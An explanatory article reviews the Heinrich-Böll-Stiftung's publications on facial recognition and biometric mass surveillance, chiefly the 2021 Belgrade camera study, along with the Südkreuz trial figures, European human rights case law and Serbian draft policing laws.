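# The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung on facial recognition, biometric mass surveillance and digital rights

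## What is the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, and what is biometric mass surveillance?

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (Heinrich Böll Foundation) is a German political foundation affiliated with the Green party, Alliance 90/The Greens. Germany has seven such foundations at federal level, each close to one party. They run political education, support partners abroad and get almost all their money from public funds. The Böll foundation, named after the novelist Heinrich Böll (1917–1985), took its present form in 1997, when three older foundations from different strands of the Green movement merged. It is legally a registered association, although *Stiftung* means "foundation". Its offices have published several texts on surveillance, the most substantial of which is a 2021 study of Belgrade's camera system.

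The foundation operates independently of the party and of its group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who we are and how we work*. It openly shares the party's outlook. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025) puts its 2024 income at €97.9 million. About two thirds was project money from the German federal government and the EU, another third was general public grants, and 0.3% came from all other sources. The foundation had 38 foreign offices in 35 places, according to the same annual report. The offices relevant here are the headquarters in Berlin and those in Brussels, Washington, Belgrade and Tel Aviv. The Washington office is a separate legal body, an independent non-profit under American tax law, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who we are*.

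Readers often credit the foundation with the work of separate Green bodies, including the party itself, the Greens/EFA group and the Green European Foundation. The Greens/EFA group, the alliance of Green and regionalist members in the European Parliament, published Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues' *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* in October 2021. This is a different study from the Belgrade one, which appeared the same year on a closely related subject. The Green European Foundation works at EU level alongside the European Green Party.

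"Biometric mass surveillance" is a campaigners' term for biometric monitoring in public places that is indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted. Biometric data are measurements of a body or of behaviour, such as a face, a fingerprint or a gait, that can identify a person. Ragazzi and colleagues define the term a little differently, as generalised monitoring without prior criminal suspicion, done at a distance, continuously, and against a database. Much of the disagreement is about the word "indiscriminate". A police force looking for ten wanted people can fairly call its search targeted. *Show Your Face and AI Tells Who You Are*, from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, also accurately calls such a search mass surveillance, because the software has to process the face of everybody who walks past to find the ten.

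### How face recognition works

Facial recognition software first finds the faces in a picture. Phones use this step, called face detection, to draw a rectangle around a face on the screen. It does not identify the person. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers called a template (also known as a feature vector or embedding). Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs until two pictures of the same person produce templates that are close together, and pictures of two different people produce templates that are far apart.

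Two photographs of the same person never produce quite the same template, because light, angle and age all change the numbers, so Ragazzi and colleagues are simplifying when they describe the template as unique to each individual. Comparing two templates *a* and *b* gives a similarity score *s(a, b)*, and the system's operator has to choose a threshold *t* above which a score counts as a match. Raising the threshold means that fewer strangers set off an alert but more wanted people are missed, and lowering it does the opposite. Better algorithms and pictures reduce both errors, but the operator still has to decide which error to tolerate more of.

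Pictures from public places are often bad. Cameras hang overhead, people look down at their phones or wear masks, and the light changes. Manufacturers like to advertise a single accuracy score from laboratory tests, but Ragazzi and colleagues warn that buyers can learn little from it about performance in the street.

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks whether the face in front of it is its owner's. Identification is one-to-many and compares an unknown face with every template on a list. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability *p*, a passer-by checked against *N* faces has a chance of about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* of setting off a false alert, which is roughly *N* times *p* when *p* is small. Doubling the watchlist therefore roughly doubles the number of false alerts. Identification does not require a name. During carnival in 2019, stewards in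 the Dutch city of 's-Hertogenbosch turned two people away from a street after a system matched their faces to a list of banned visitors.

Police can run a one-to-many search in real time, while the person is still in front of the camera, or retrospectively, on stored images. Retrospective searches are far more common in Europe. In Germany, investigators submit a picture of a suspect and get back a list of candidates for specialists to examine. In its *Evaluierungsbericht IGD-EB-2019-01* (2019), the research institute Fraunhofer IGD tested four commercial products for this purpose, with lists that ran to 100 faces. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) introduced a new system in September 2024, and searches and hits have since risen sharply, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026). The BKA's head, Holger Münch, put the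 system's error rate below one percent, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which type of error he meant.

Retrospective search is also seriously intrusive. AlgorithmWatch points out that police can use stored recordings to reconstruct where someone has been, and with whom, over months or years.

### The test at Südkreuz station

Both sides of the German debate cite a trial at Südkreuz, a large railway station in Berlin. From 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, the Federal Police ran three manufacturers' facial recognition systems on live video from the station's cameras. In the first phase, they stored photographs of 312 volunteers as if these were wanted people. The volunteers carried transponders, as DW's *Facial recognition surveillance test extended* describes, so that the police knew when one of them had passed and could count how often the software missed them. The stored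 photographs were high quality for the first six months, but for the second six the police used stills from the station's cameras because real photographs of wanted people are often poor.

The Interior Ministry announced a recognition rate of 80%. The Federal Police's final report gave more detail, and members of the Left party cited its figures in a parliamentary question, published with the government's answers in the Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). The 80% is for a combination of all three systems, in which a match by any one of them triggered an alert. Combined this way, they recognised 76.7% of volunteers in the first phase and just over 80% in the second, and wrongly flagged 0.67% and 0.34% of people respectively. When an alert required the systems to agree, the false match rate in the second phase fell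 to 0.00018%, but the recognition rate also fell, to about two thirds.

Critics preferred a lower number, 68.5%, though accounts differ on what it measures. Daniel Leisegang, in Eurozine's *The end of anonymity*, says it is the average for the best of the three systems, while the Left's members say it is the average of the single systems in the first phase. Either way, a police force that bought one system could not have relied on 80%.

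The false-match rate is even less clear. The government counted 4,397 false matches among some 930,000 people checked in the first phase and 6,760 among about 2,010,000 in the second. The second-phase figures give the reported rate of 0.34%, but the first-phase figures give 0.47% rather than the reported 0.67%, and the government did not explain the gap. The ministry also claimed a rate of one in 1,000, which DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) repeated. That is well below both combined rates, so the ministry may have been referring to a single system.

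The trial also left some things untested. The second-phase photographs came from the same cameras that were then used for recognition. The government replied that other stations have similar equipment, which is true but does not address the shared lighting and angles. More seriously, the government responds to worries about false matches by saying that an officer will compare the two pictures and dismiss the error at once, but it conceded that the trial had not included this check.

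### What the percentages mean in a crowd

Suppose 90,000 passengers use a station in a day and ten of them are wanted. The system recognises 80% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. (The 0.5% is illustrative, but it lies between the two combined rates from Südkreuz.) The police get 8 correct alerts and about 450 false ones (0.5% of 89,990), so a little under 2% of alerts are correct, or 8 / (8 + 450). False alerts outnumber correct ones because almost everyone in the station is not wanted, and even a small percentage of such a large group is many people.

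The same sum with the rates from the trial, as the Left's members quoted them, gives the following.

| Setting | Wanted people recognised, of 10 | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (80%, 0.5%) | 8 | 450 | 1.7% |
| Phase 1, any system matches (76.7%, 0.67%) | 7.7 | 603 | 1.3% |
| Phase 2, any system matches (about 80%, 0.34%) | 8 | 306 | 2.5% |
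| Phase 2, systems must agree (about 67%, 0.00018%) | 6.7 | 0.2 | 98% |

The last row shows that false alerts almost disappear if the police accept missing one more wanted person in ten. This weakens the argument that the arithmetic alone makes live face recognition unworkable, because the number of false alarms depends partly on how the operator sets the system. The conditions were favourable, with a short watchlist and pictures from the same cameras, so nobody should expect 98% in ordinary use. The Federal Police leaned towards the looser combination, noting in their report that it could significantly raise the chance of finding a wanted person.

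Published accounts often confuse the two kinds of error. Leisegang took the official 80% and concluded that 18,000 of around 90,000 daily passengers "were falsely identified". That is 20% of all passengers, but the 20% is a miss rate and applies only to people on the watchlist. In the example, ten passengers are on the watchlist, so the system misses two. Missing them is a failure of policing, but it doesn't harm the 89,990 passengers who aren't on the list. The number of innocent people flagged depends on the false-match rate, which can't be calculated from the 80%.

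The figures for London cause similar confusion. Fortune's *Privacy, bias and safety* (2020) reported that the Metropolitan Police claimed a false positive rate of 0.1%, while an independent evaluation found the system wrong 81% of the time. Both figures can be right, because the police divided the errors by all the faces scanned, while the evaluators divided them by the number of alerts. In the worked example above, a single system wrongly flags about 0.5% of innocent passengers, yet 98% of its alerts are wrong.

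### The objections, and the police case

Greater accuracy does not answer the objection that facial recognition takes away people's anonymity. A stranger filmed by an ordinary camera stays anonymous unless someone recognises him, but once software can turn his face into a template, the police can look for him in any recording. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called for a ban on these grounds in 2024, arguing that every public appearance becomes a record open to detailed analysis (linus, 2024, *CCC calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces*). The German government saw no intrusion at Südkreuz that went substantially beyond ordinary video surveillance, and stressed that only volunteers took part. Yet by its own count, the systems checked about 2.9 million passers-by in the evaluated weeks alone, and only some 300 people had volunteered. How serious this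 is depends largely on what happens to the templates that match nobody. Deleting them immediately answers part of the worry, but the cameras stay in place and a government could later change the rule.

People who expect the police to identify them may stay away from demonstrations, even lawful ones. AlgorithmWatch gives the example of Argentina, where the government threatened, two days before a large planned protest, to identify participants by their faces and cut their social benefits. Few people came. The prospect of losing benefits may have deterred them more than the cameras did, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of cameras alone. But facial recognition makes such a threat believable, because without it no government could hope to name thousands of people in a crowd. AlgorithmWatch also reports arrests in Russia of people whom software had identified from images of Alexei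 Navalny's funeral.

Error rates also differ between groups. Software trained mostly on white and male faces tends to do worse on others. Ragazzi and colleagues cite Gender Shades, a project led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, which found a wide gap between light-skinned men and dark-skinned women. It tested programs that guess a person's gender, so it is only indirect evidence about identification. Individual cases provide more direct evidence. Software wrongly matched a man in Detroit to a shoplifter in 2018, and the city later paid him compensation and stopped allowing arrests based on a face match alone. When asked about darker-skinned travellers at Südkreuz, the government offered no breakdown of the results, and it had no access to the algorithms, which are trade secrets.

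In the Bundestag paper, the German government defended police use of face recognition by arguing that officers watching monitors start to miss details after about 20 minutes, whereas software does not tire. It said the software should only raise an alert and leave the decision to an officer. Dieter Romann, then head of the Federal Police, called the technology "a major victory for security" because it would help officers find offenders without extra checks on everyone else. The argument is strongest in a manhunt for a terrorist suspect, when police have a good photograph and the watchlist can be as short as one face. A few hundred false alerts in a day may then be acceptable. The argument is much weaker for permanent cameras at every large station, and the Südkreuz trial gives it little support because it measured how often software recognised volunteers, not whether anyone was safer. Horst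 Seehofer, the interior minister at the time, shelved a plan for 135 stations and 14 airports in early 2020. In July 2026 the Bundestag approved a narrower use, allowing the Federal Police to use live face recognition in certain emergencies, although too few members were present for the vote to be final, as Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reported.

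## What did the foundation's study of Belgrade find and argue?

The foundation's Brussels and Washington offices published *Biometrics in Belgrade*, by Danilo Krivokapić and colleagues, in May 2021 as part of a series on multilateralism. The writers disclose that they worked at the SHARE Foundation, a Belgrade digital rights organisation that Krivokapić directs and that had campaigned against the city's camera system since 2019. The paper is an advocate's account, but much of it rests on the Serbian interior ministry's own documents and on material from Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied the cameras.

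### How the cameras came to Belgrade

Serbia and China signed an agreement on economic and technical cooperation in 2009. In 2011 the Serbian government began talks with Huawei about a "Safe Society" project, and in 2014 the interior ministry and Huawei signed a memorandum of understanding. Huawei sells such systems worldwide as "Safe City". Vrsaljko (2024) explains in *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights* that the range includes command centres, cameras and software for recognising faces, reading number plates and tracking crowds. The ministry made no major public announcement until December 2017. In early 2019 the interior minister and the police director said that Belgrade would get 1,000 cameras at 800 locations, all able to support face and number plate recognition.

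In February 2019 SHARE filed a freedom of information request asking where the cameras would go and how the ministry had chosen the locations and bought the equipment. The ministry refused, partly because it said the procurement papers were confidential. But Huawei had published a detailed case study of the project on its own website. Krivokapić recalls in *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition* that SHARE publicised the case study in March and the page was gone the next day. An archived copy survives.

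A new data protection law, in force from August 2019, gave the critics firmer ground. Under it, the ministry had to write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the purpose, necessity, risks and safeguards of a risky system, and get the approval of Serbia's data protection commissioner. It submitted one in September 2019. SHARE and two other organisations replied in the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Serbia's MoI Should Suspend the Introduction of Smart Video Surveillance Systems* that the ministry had assessed no risks to citizens' rights and had not shown that the system was necessary. The commissioner also found that the assessment did not meet the law's requirements, according to Statewatch's *Serbia*. (The authors of the 2021 study call SHARE and its camera initiative the only civil society organisations in Serbia actively tackling digital privacy, which is unfair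 to the two that had joined them here.)

The ministry submitted another assessment in April 2020, during the pandemic state of emergency. This one disclosed that the police would have 8,100 cameras. That figure included body cameras, handheld terminals and cameras in vehicles, so it didn't mean that the plan for 1,000 street cameras had grown eightfold. The system would detect the face of every person who walked through a covered area. The police would use it for "profiling", which the ministry didn't explain, and could share the data with "authorized recipients", whom it defined only broadly. The commissioner rejected this assessment too, saying that the government had no legal basis for processing biometric data from cameras in public places, but the ministry continued to install cameras.

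### The volunteers' count

SHARE led an initiative called Thousands of Cameras (#hiljadekamera), which asked residents to report cameras and put the ones it could verify on a public map. The website opened in May 2020. By July, volunteers had mapped 689 cameras, about twice as many as the police had listed, according to *SHARE Foundation presents #hiljadekamera* (2020) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. The figures published since 2019 are as follows.

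| Date | Who gave the figure | Cameras | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Interior minister and police director, as a plan | 1,000 | 800 |
| July 2020 | Volunteers | 689 | – |
| January 2021 | Ministry's website | – | 243 |
| March 2021 | Volunteers | 1,055 | 473 |
| 2024 | Police, as cited by Krivokapić | over 1,000 | 600 |

In the 2021 study, the volunteers list nearly twice as many locations as the ministry. The study uses the ministry's list as it stood in January and the volunteers' total from March, while installation was still going on, so a slow update may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 230 locations. The later police figure of 600 also suggests that the volunteers had not exaggerated.

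It is harder to accept the larger claim in the study's summary that Serbia had deployed enough equipment to cover practically all of Belgrade's public spaces. In the main text, the authors write more cautiously that the city was "on track" for this. Cameras at 473 places can watch the main squares and junctions of a city of well over a million people, but nowhere near every street.

A map of cameras also cannot show what the police do with the pictures. Slobodan Nedeljković, a senior interior ministry official, told a parliamentary hearing on 10 May 2021 that the face recognition system was not in use, in part because the commissioner had found no legal basis for it. The study reports his statement and accepts that the police seemed to be using the cameras mainly for ordinary video surveillance, but warns that they could activate the biometric functions "with the turn of a switch". This was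 probably too strong, since Krivokapić told Vrsaljko in 2024 that the ministry had not acquired any face recognition software. Still, the worry was reasonable, because buying software is much quicker than installing a thousand cameras. The study documents equipment that could support biometric mass surveillance, but it contains no evidence that the police were carrying it out.

### Did Serbian law allow it?

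The authors call biometric mass surveillance illegal in Serbia. They argue that no adequate Serbian law authorised the processing and that surveillance on this scale is disproportionate, but they do not clearly separate these two reasons. The difference matters because parliament can supply a missing law, while passing a law would not fix a lack of proportionality.

The argument that facial recognition lacked a legal basis was strong. Serbia's data protection law prohibits processing biometric data in principle, and allows the police to process personal data only where this is necessary for their tasks and proportionate to the purpose. The commissioner agreed that the legal basis was lacking, and Nedeljković cited that opinion in parliament.

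A 2018 Serbian law on police records did mention biometric data from video recording, as Pisarić (2026) points out in *Personal Data Processing by the Police in Serbia*. It doesn't specify which types of biometric data the ministry may keep, and she concludes that the provision conflicts with the data protection law. The study's argument from the ban on fully automated decisions is weaker, because if an officer checks each alert before anyone is stopped, the officer arguably makes the decision and the ban may not apply.

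A new law could have fixed all these problems. According to the study, Serbia copied the EU's data protection rules almost word for word. The EU directive on police data lets the police process biometric data where this is strictly necessary and a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The Serbian government proposed such a law later in 2021.

### Could any law allow it?

The study argues that the system would be disproportionate even if a new law authorised it, because of the scale of the surveillance, the sensitivity of the data and the risks to other rights, including freedom of assembly and the presumption of innocence. It cites the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Serbia in cases against it. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate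 aim and is "necessary in a democratic society".

*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) concerned phone tapping. Russian law made mobile operators install equipment that gave the security services direct access to calls. (The Belgrade study wrongly states that the operators installed it illegally.) The Court found a violation because the law had too few safeguards and because people could hardly challenge an interception they never learned about. The second reason applies well to face recognition, since passers-by don't know that software has checked their faces either. But a better law can fix poor safeguards, so *Zakharov* gives little support to the claim that no law would be enough.

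*Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003) is less relevant. Street cameras filmed a man who was carrying a knife and meant to kill himself, and the authorities used the footage to find him and stop him. The violation occurred when they later released the footage to show how well the cameras worked, without properly hiding his identity.

The strongest precedent for the study's argument is *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). English police kept fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles after criminal cases ended without a conviction. A statute allowed this, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation, writing that it "was struck by the blanket and indiscriminate nature of the power". A statute is therefore not enough when the power it grants is indiscriminate, and storing the face of everyone who crosses a square is open to the same objection. But the Court did not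 condemn police databases as such, so a government can respond to the ruling by keeping less data, about fewer people, for a shorter time.

The study also lists *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* as pending, but the Court's Grand Chamber decided the case on 25 May 2021. It found the British rules on bulk interception of communications deficient but accepted that states may intercept in bulk if the safeguards are strong enough. The ruling makes it harder to argue that mass surveillance is disproportionate by its nature.

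None of these judgments was about live face recognition, which the European Court of Human Rights took up two years later in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure of an arrested activist. The police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the underground several days later. He had committed a minor administrative offence by demonstrating alone with an object of this kind without giving notice. He could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Court accepted that they had, because the government neither denied it nor explained how else the police had found him so fast.

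The Court unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and to freedom of expression. It called the technology "highly intrusive", required the highest level of justification for live use, and criticised Russian law for allowing biometric processing for any offence, however minor. It also repeated an earlier finding that storing police photographs interferes with private life if the police could run face recognition on them. That finding supports the Belgrade study, which dealt with a capability the police said they were not using.

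But the judges expressly declined to decide whether face recognition can be justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, notes that they never asked whether the technology is inherently incompatible with Article 8, and suggests that their silence may even count against a ban grounded in fundamental rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, went further in guidelines that the Court quoted but did not adopt, writing that remote biometric identification in public "does not have a place in a democratic society".

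The judgments suggest that a law allowing the Serbian police to scan everybody, for any offence, would very likely breach the Convention. A law allowing scans to find a kidnapped child, with a judge's permission and immediate deletion of every face that matches nobody, might well comply. The proportionality argument is therefore convincing against the system that the ministry described in April 2020. But it doesn't establish that every law permitting live face recognition would breach the Convention, so it can't support the total ban that the authors wanted.

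### What the authors recommended

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, on 21 April 2021, a few weeks before the study appeared. The draft banned real-time face recognition by police in public places but made exceptions for terrorism and other serious crimes. The study called on the Commission to replace this with a "comprehensive and indefinite ban" on any processing of biometric data that enables mass surveillance of public places. This ban would have covered both real-time and retrospective identification, with no exception for the police. EU legislators later settled on a much narrower prohibition. Even a total ban would not have bound the Belgrade police directly, because Serbia is only a candidate for EU membership.

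Most of the other recommendations are more general. The study urged international bodies such as the Council of Europe to issue firmer statements and exchange experience with civil society, and data protection authorities to supervise surveillance much more closely. It called for a global mechanism to hold technology companies responsible for misuse of their systems, but did not say who would run it. It also recommended that governments explain their criteria for keeping the data they collect and base any use of the technology on transparent legal rules. Both demands make sense if the police are going to use face recognition, but are largely unnecessary if the law bans it. Perhaps they were meant as a fallback for countries that refused a ban.

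The study also dwells on Huawei's nationality, mentioning the company's links to security scandals elsewhere and China's growing influence in the Balkans, but it offers no evidence that data from Belgrade reached China. Its legal objections would apply equally to cameras from a German manufacturer.

### The government's case

According to Krivokapić, officials presented the project as a matter of safety and assured citizens that nobody could abuse it. In the first impact assessment, the ministry cited effects on crime and countries that rely heavily on video surveillance. SHARE and its two partners answered that the ministry had overstated the benefits by choosing its research selectively, and had ignored places that were restricting such systems. Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act* reported that when the government proposed a law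 in 2022, the Professional Association of the Police welcomed it, warned against giving it "political connotations" and stressed that EU countries had long been debating face recognition too.

This argument has some merit. Krivokapić told Vrsaljko that such surveillance helps to reduce petty street crime, though he thought the harm far outweighed this benefit. He also said that serious criminals can easily evade it, so it does not help against terrorism or organised crime. That claim is too sweeping, since the judges in *Glukhin* thought it beyond dispute that the fight against both depends to a great extent on modern means of identification. The comparison with the EU has also become more useful to the Serbian government since 2021, because the AI Act allows some exceptions.

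It is harder to tell whether Serbia's institutions would keep the police within such exceptions. Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy told the newspaper *Politika* that the 2022 draft would create a police force tailored "to the party in power". By then, the ministry had refused to release basic information and had kept installing cameras after the commissioner twice rejected its assessments. Given that record, an assurance from the government that nobody will abuse the system is not enough.

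### Serbia since 2021

In late summer 2021 the interior ministry opened a little-noticed consultation on a draft Law on Internal Affairs, which would have given the police a legal basis for biometric surveillance in public places. Serbia would have become the first European country with permanent indiscriminate surveillance of its citizens, according to the SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia*. SHARE found the draft shortly before the consultation closed and gathered reactions from members of the European Parliament and human rights organisations. The interior minister withdrew the draft within two days. In *Draft withdrawal a step towards moratorium on biometric surveillance*, SHARE then asked for a moratorium, but the ministry prepared a second version instead.

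That version appeared in December 2022. Article 44 would have allowed the police to capture and automatically analyse biometric data in public places, and given the authorities access to video feeds from other operators, including private ones, according to Amnesty International's *Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs of Republic of Serbia* (2023). Under a companion draft, the police would have kept photographs with biometric facial features for 72 hours, according to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*. The package would have answered the objection that no law existed, but not the objection about proportionality, because the police would have collected facial data from people they had no reason to suspect. The government withdrew it on 26 December. Ana Brnabić, then prime minister, initiated the withdrawal and promised an inclusive consultation,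 according to Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023).

Meanwhile, the equipment spread to other cities. Vrsaljko cites a Radio Free Europe investigation that found 42 cities and municipalities had ordered video surveillance equipment through a single company, and at least ten had bought cameras capable of face recognition. In Novi Sad, about 200 city buses send their recordings to central software that can recognise faces, according to *BIRN pazi mreza masovnog nadzora snimaju te biometrijske kamere*, Vreme's report on a journalistic investigation. In *Sistem u riziku*, a later SHARE study, Ristić and Bajčeta (2025) still counted more than a thousand Huawei cameras in Belgrade capable of face recognition.

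None of this proves that the police were identifying people on the street. Many people reported that the police had done so at protests in Belgrade, but the commissioner found that they had not. Krivokapić thinks that believing the police were doing it was enough to frighten people.

In April 2026 the ministry published a third draft Law on Internal Affairs, this time under pressure from the EU, along with a separate draft on police data. The National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) explain that Serbia had promised the law in a reform plan that gives it access to EU funds, and had to deliver it by June 2026. The ministry had removed the most disputed provisions on biometric surveillance. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Коментар на Нацрт закона о обради података о личности* (2026) praised this but objected that the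 ministry had set minimum periods for keeping some data where the law calls for maximum ones. The Belgrade Centre for Human Rights' *Statement concerning the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) concentrated instead on bans on movement in public places, which the police could extend repeatedly, and on pepper spray against people who resist passively.

Removing the provisions left Serbia roughly where it had been in 2021. The cameras were in place, but no law clearly permitted biometric surveillance or explicitly banned it. In May 2026 the ministry reported on the consultation without publishing a revised draft, and it is unclear whether parliament has since passed the law. Mijatovic reports in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law* that on 30 July the justice ministry published a new draft data protection law with rules on biometric identification, AI and video surveillance of public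 areas. Operators of high-risk AI systems would need an impact assessment and an opinion from the commissioner. The consultation ran until 10 September.

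## What else has the foundation published and organised on surveillance and digital rights?

The foundation has published a good deal on surveillance besides the Belgrade study, but little of it concerns facial recognition. The most detailed text, Thorsten Wetzling's *Germany's Troubled Trajectory with Mass Surveillance and the European Search for Safeguards* (2020), describes how Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, came to intercept foreigners' calls and internet traffic in bulk, and how slowly the law caught up. The foundation commissioned the paper with the Israel Public Policy Institute, a think tank, and published it through its Tel Aviv office. Wetzling was an outside expert. He introduced himself in a later Tech Policy Press interview, *Tracking Oversight of Surveillance in the US and EU*, as a head of research at the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank.

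### How Germany legalised bulk interception

Wetzling's paper is about communications that both begin and end outside Germany, and he expressly leaves out the police work of the BKA. The BND can reportedly copy 1.2 trillion internet connections a day at a single German exchange point, and then uses filters to keep what is relevant and lawful. Biometrics come up once, in the summary, where he mentions facial recognition among the technologies that will give governments more data to search.

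Experts estimated that this foreign traffic made up 90% of the BND's signals intelligence in 2015, yet until December 2016 no statute dealt with it specifically. When pressed, the government pointed to a vague clause about the service's general mandate. Neither the parliamentary oversight committee nor the data protection commissioner had any say. In 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, former judge Bertold Huber argued in an article that much of the practice lacked a legal basis. The article helped bring about a parliamentary inquiry, and the governing coalition eventually passed a law. Wetzling thinks it did so mostly because people inside the system wanted legal certainty.

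The 2016 law banned economic espionage and required written agreements with foreign partner services. But it did not set up a court-like body to authorise surveillance, such as those in Sweden and the United States, and it gave foreigners abroad no constitutional protection. A German civil liberties group, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, and five media organisations challenged the law. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found it largely unconstitutional, ruled that the BND must respect the privacy and press freedom of foreigners abroad, and gave the Bundestag until the end of 2021 to rewrite it.

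The court accepted bulk interception, provided that the new law contained many safeguards. A body resembling a court would have to review the key steps, some of them in advance, and its decisions would be final. An administrative body would make random checks of the whole process on its own initiative. The overseers would need the means to test the filters that separate Germans' communications from everyone else's. They would also need access to material from foreign services, which intelligence agencies normally withhold from them under a "third party rule". Journalists and others who depend on confidentiality would get extra protection.

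Wetzling's own proposals include giving overseers software that looks for patterns of misuse and alerts them, since they can hardly inspect so much data by hand. He also wants common European standards, because a service under strict rules at home can otherwise get round them by cooperating with a partner that has none.

He accepts that governments can have legitimate reasons for surveillance and never calls for a ban, but he rejects the view that more freedom always means less security. He thinks whether a system counts as "mass surveillance" depends on the legal safeguards and how they work in practice. He cites David Anderson, formerly Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who warned against using the term where the law properly restricts access to the data. By that test, the same cameras might count as mass surveillance in Belgrade but not in a country with strong oversight.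 Campaigners against biometric surveillance would disagree, because they object to the scanning itself.

Some of Wetzling's remedies would suit face recognition well. When police promise to delete every face that matches nobody, they ask the public to trust an automatic step that outsiders cannot see, much like the BND's filters. An inspector with access to the system could check it. But Wetzling also gives campaigners a reason to distrust regulation, writing that many of the reforms after Snowden arguably aimed above all to secure "the continuation of a sweeping practice". The Serbian interior ministry attempted something similar when it proposed the law after installing the cameras.

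### The European Parliament webinar and the question of a ban

The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament listed Simon Ilse, head of the foundation's Belgrade office, as a speaker at its webinar on facial recognition in public places on 26 January 2021. The group was already calling for a ban, about three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The webinar announcement, Greens/EFA's *Face surveillance vs Facial Authentication* (2021), mentions the foundation only as Ilse's employer.

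The other listed speakers were Lotte Houwing of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom; Nakeema Stefflbauer of the German non-profit FrauenLoop; Deborah Raji of the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI; and Irina Orssich, a team leader for AI policy at the Commission. The draft programme began with a ten-minute statement on Belgrade, followed by a panel on how unlocking a phone differs from searching a crowd, and then a ten-minute response from the Commission. *Face surveillance vs Facial Authentication* (2021), a calendar entry by Patrick Breyer, the member of parliament who was due to close the event, includes neither Raji nor the separate slot on Belgrade, so the plan evidently changed.

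Both texts are announcements. No recording or summary seems to be public, so it is not known what Ilse said or how the Commission's official replied. The organisers promised that Ilse would describe Serbia, where they said biometric mass surveillance was "already a lived reality". The later study by Krivokapić and his co-authors shows that this was an overstatement, though Ilse may well have been more careful when he spoke.

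The foundation has also published an argument against a permanent ban. In *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which the Hong Kong office published first, the philosopher Alexandre Erler discusses the Commission's draft. He grants that the threat to privacy and the risk of wrongful arrests can make a ban look like the best option, but argues that an indefinite ban would probably have "significant opportunity costs" for society's ability to prevent crime. He wants a public debate about whether, and under what conditions, the police may use the technology, and suggests a temporary moratorium in the meantime.

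Erler gives no evidence of how large those costs would be. He also hopes for technical solutions to inaccuracy and bias, but these would not answer the objection about anonymity. Still, SHARE also asked for a moratorium in Serbia in 2021, so he and the campaigners could support the same measure in the short run. His commentary appeared less than a year after the Belgrade study called for an indefinite ban, and neither text should be read as the foundation's official position.

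### When data and powers change hands

Angela Chen's *Afghanistan forces digital ethics reckoning* (2021), published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, explains that the Americans and the Afghan government spent years collecting biometric data with handheld devices called HIIDE. They used the database to spot suspected terrorists and to confirm the identity of Afghans who worked with the military. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they also took whatever records had been left behind, and could use them to identify Afghans they considered collaborators.

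Chen, writing within weeks of the takeover, could say only that the Taliban had reportedly seized American equipment and that many people feared the consequences. Hofstetter (2024) writes in *Gendered and Postcolonial Perspectives on Data Weaponization in Armed Conflict* that these fears came true, and that the Taliban soon made it known that they had biometric data and were using it to hunt down people who had worked with foreign organisations or the former government. Such a statement frightens people whether or not the searches succeed, so it is poor evidence of how many Afghans the data exposed.

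Chen cites the lawyer Nema Milaninia's point that the United Nations or the International Criminal Court might need such records to establish what had happened in the country, so she does not simply recommend destroying them. Her main complaint, taken from Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now, is that aid agencies and international bodies collect sensitive data without asking who might use it later. Privacy experts had raised similar concerns about national identity schemes in India and Kenya.

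Of the foundation's other texts, this one adds the most to the case against biometric surveillance. People can change a password but not their faces, so a biometric database stays useful to whoever takes it over, and legal safeguards offer no protection once the government that enforced them has gone. This argument applies mainly to stored data, and much less to a live system that really deletes every face without a match.

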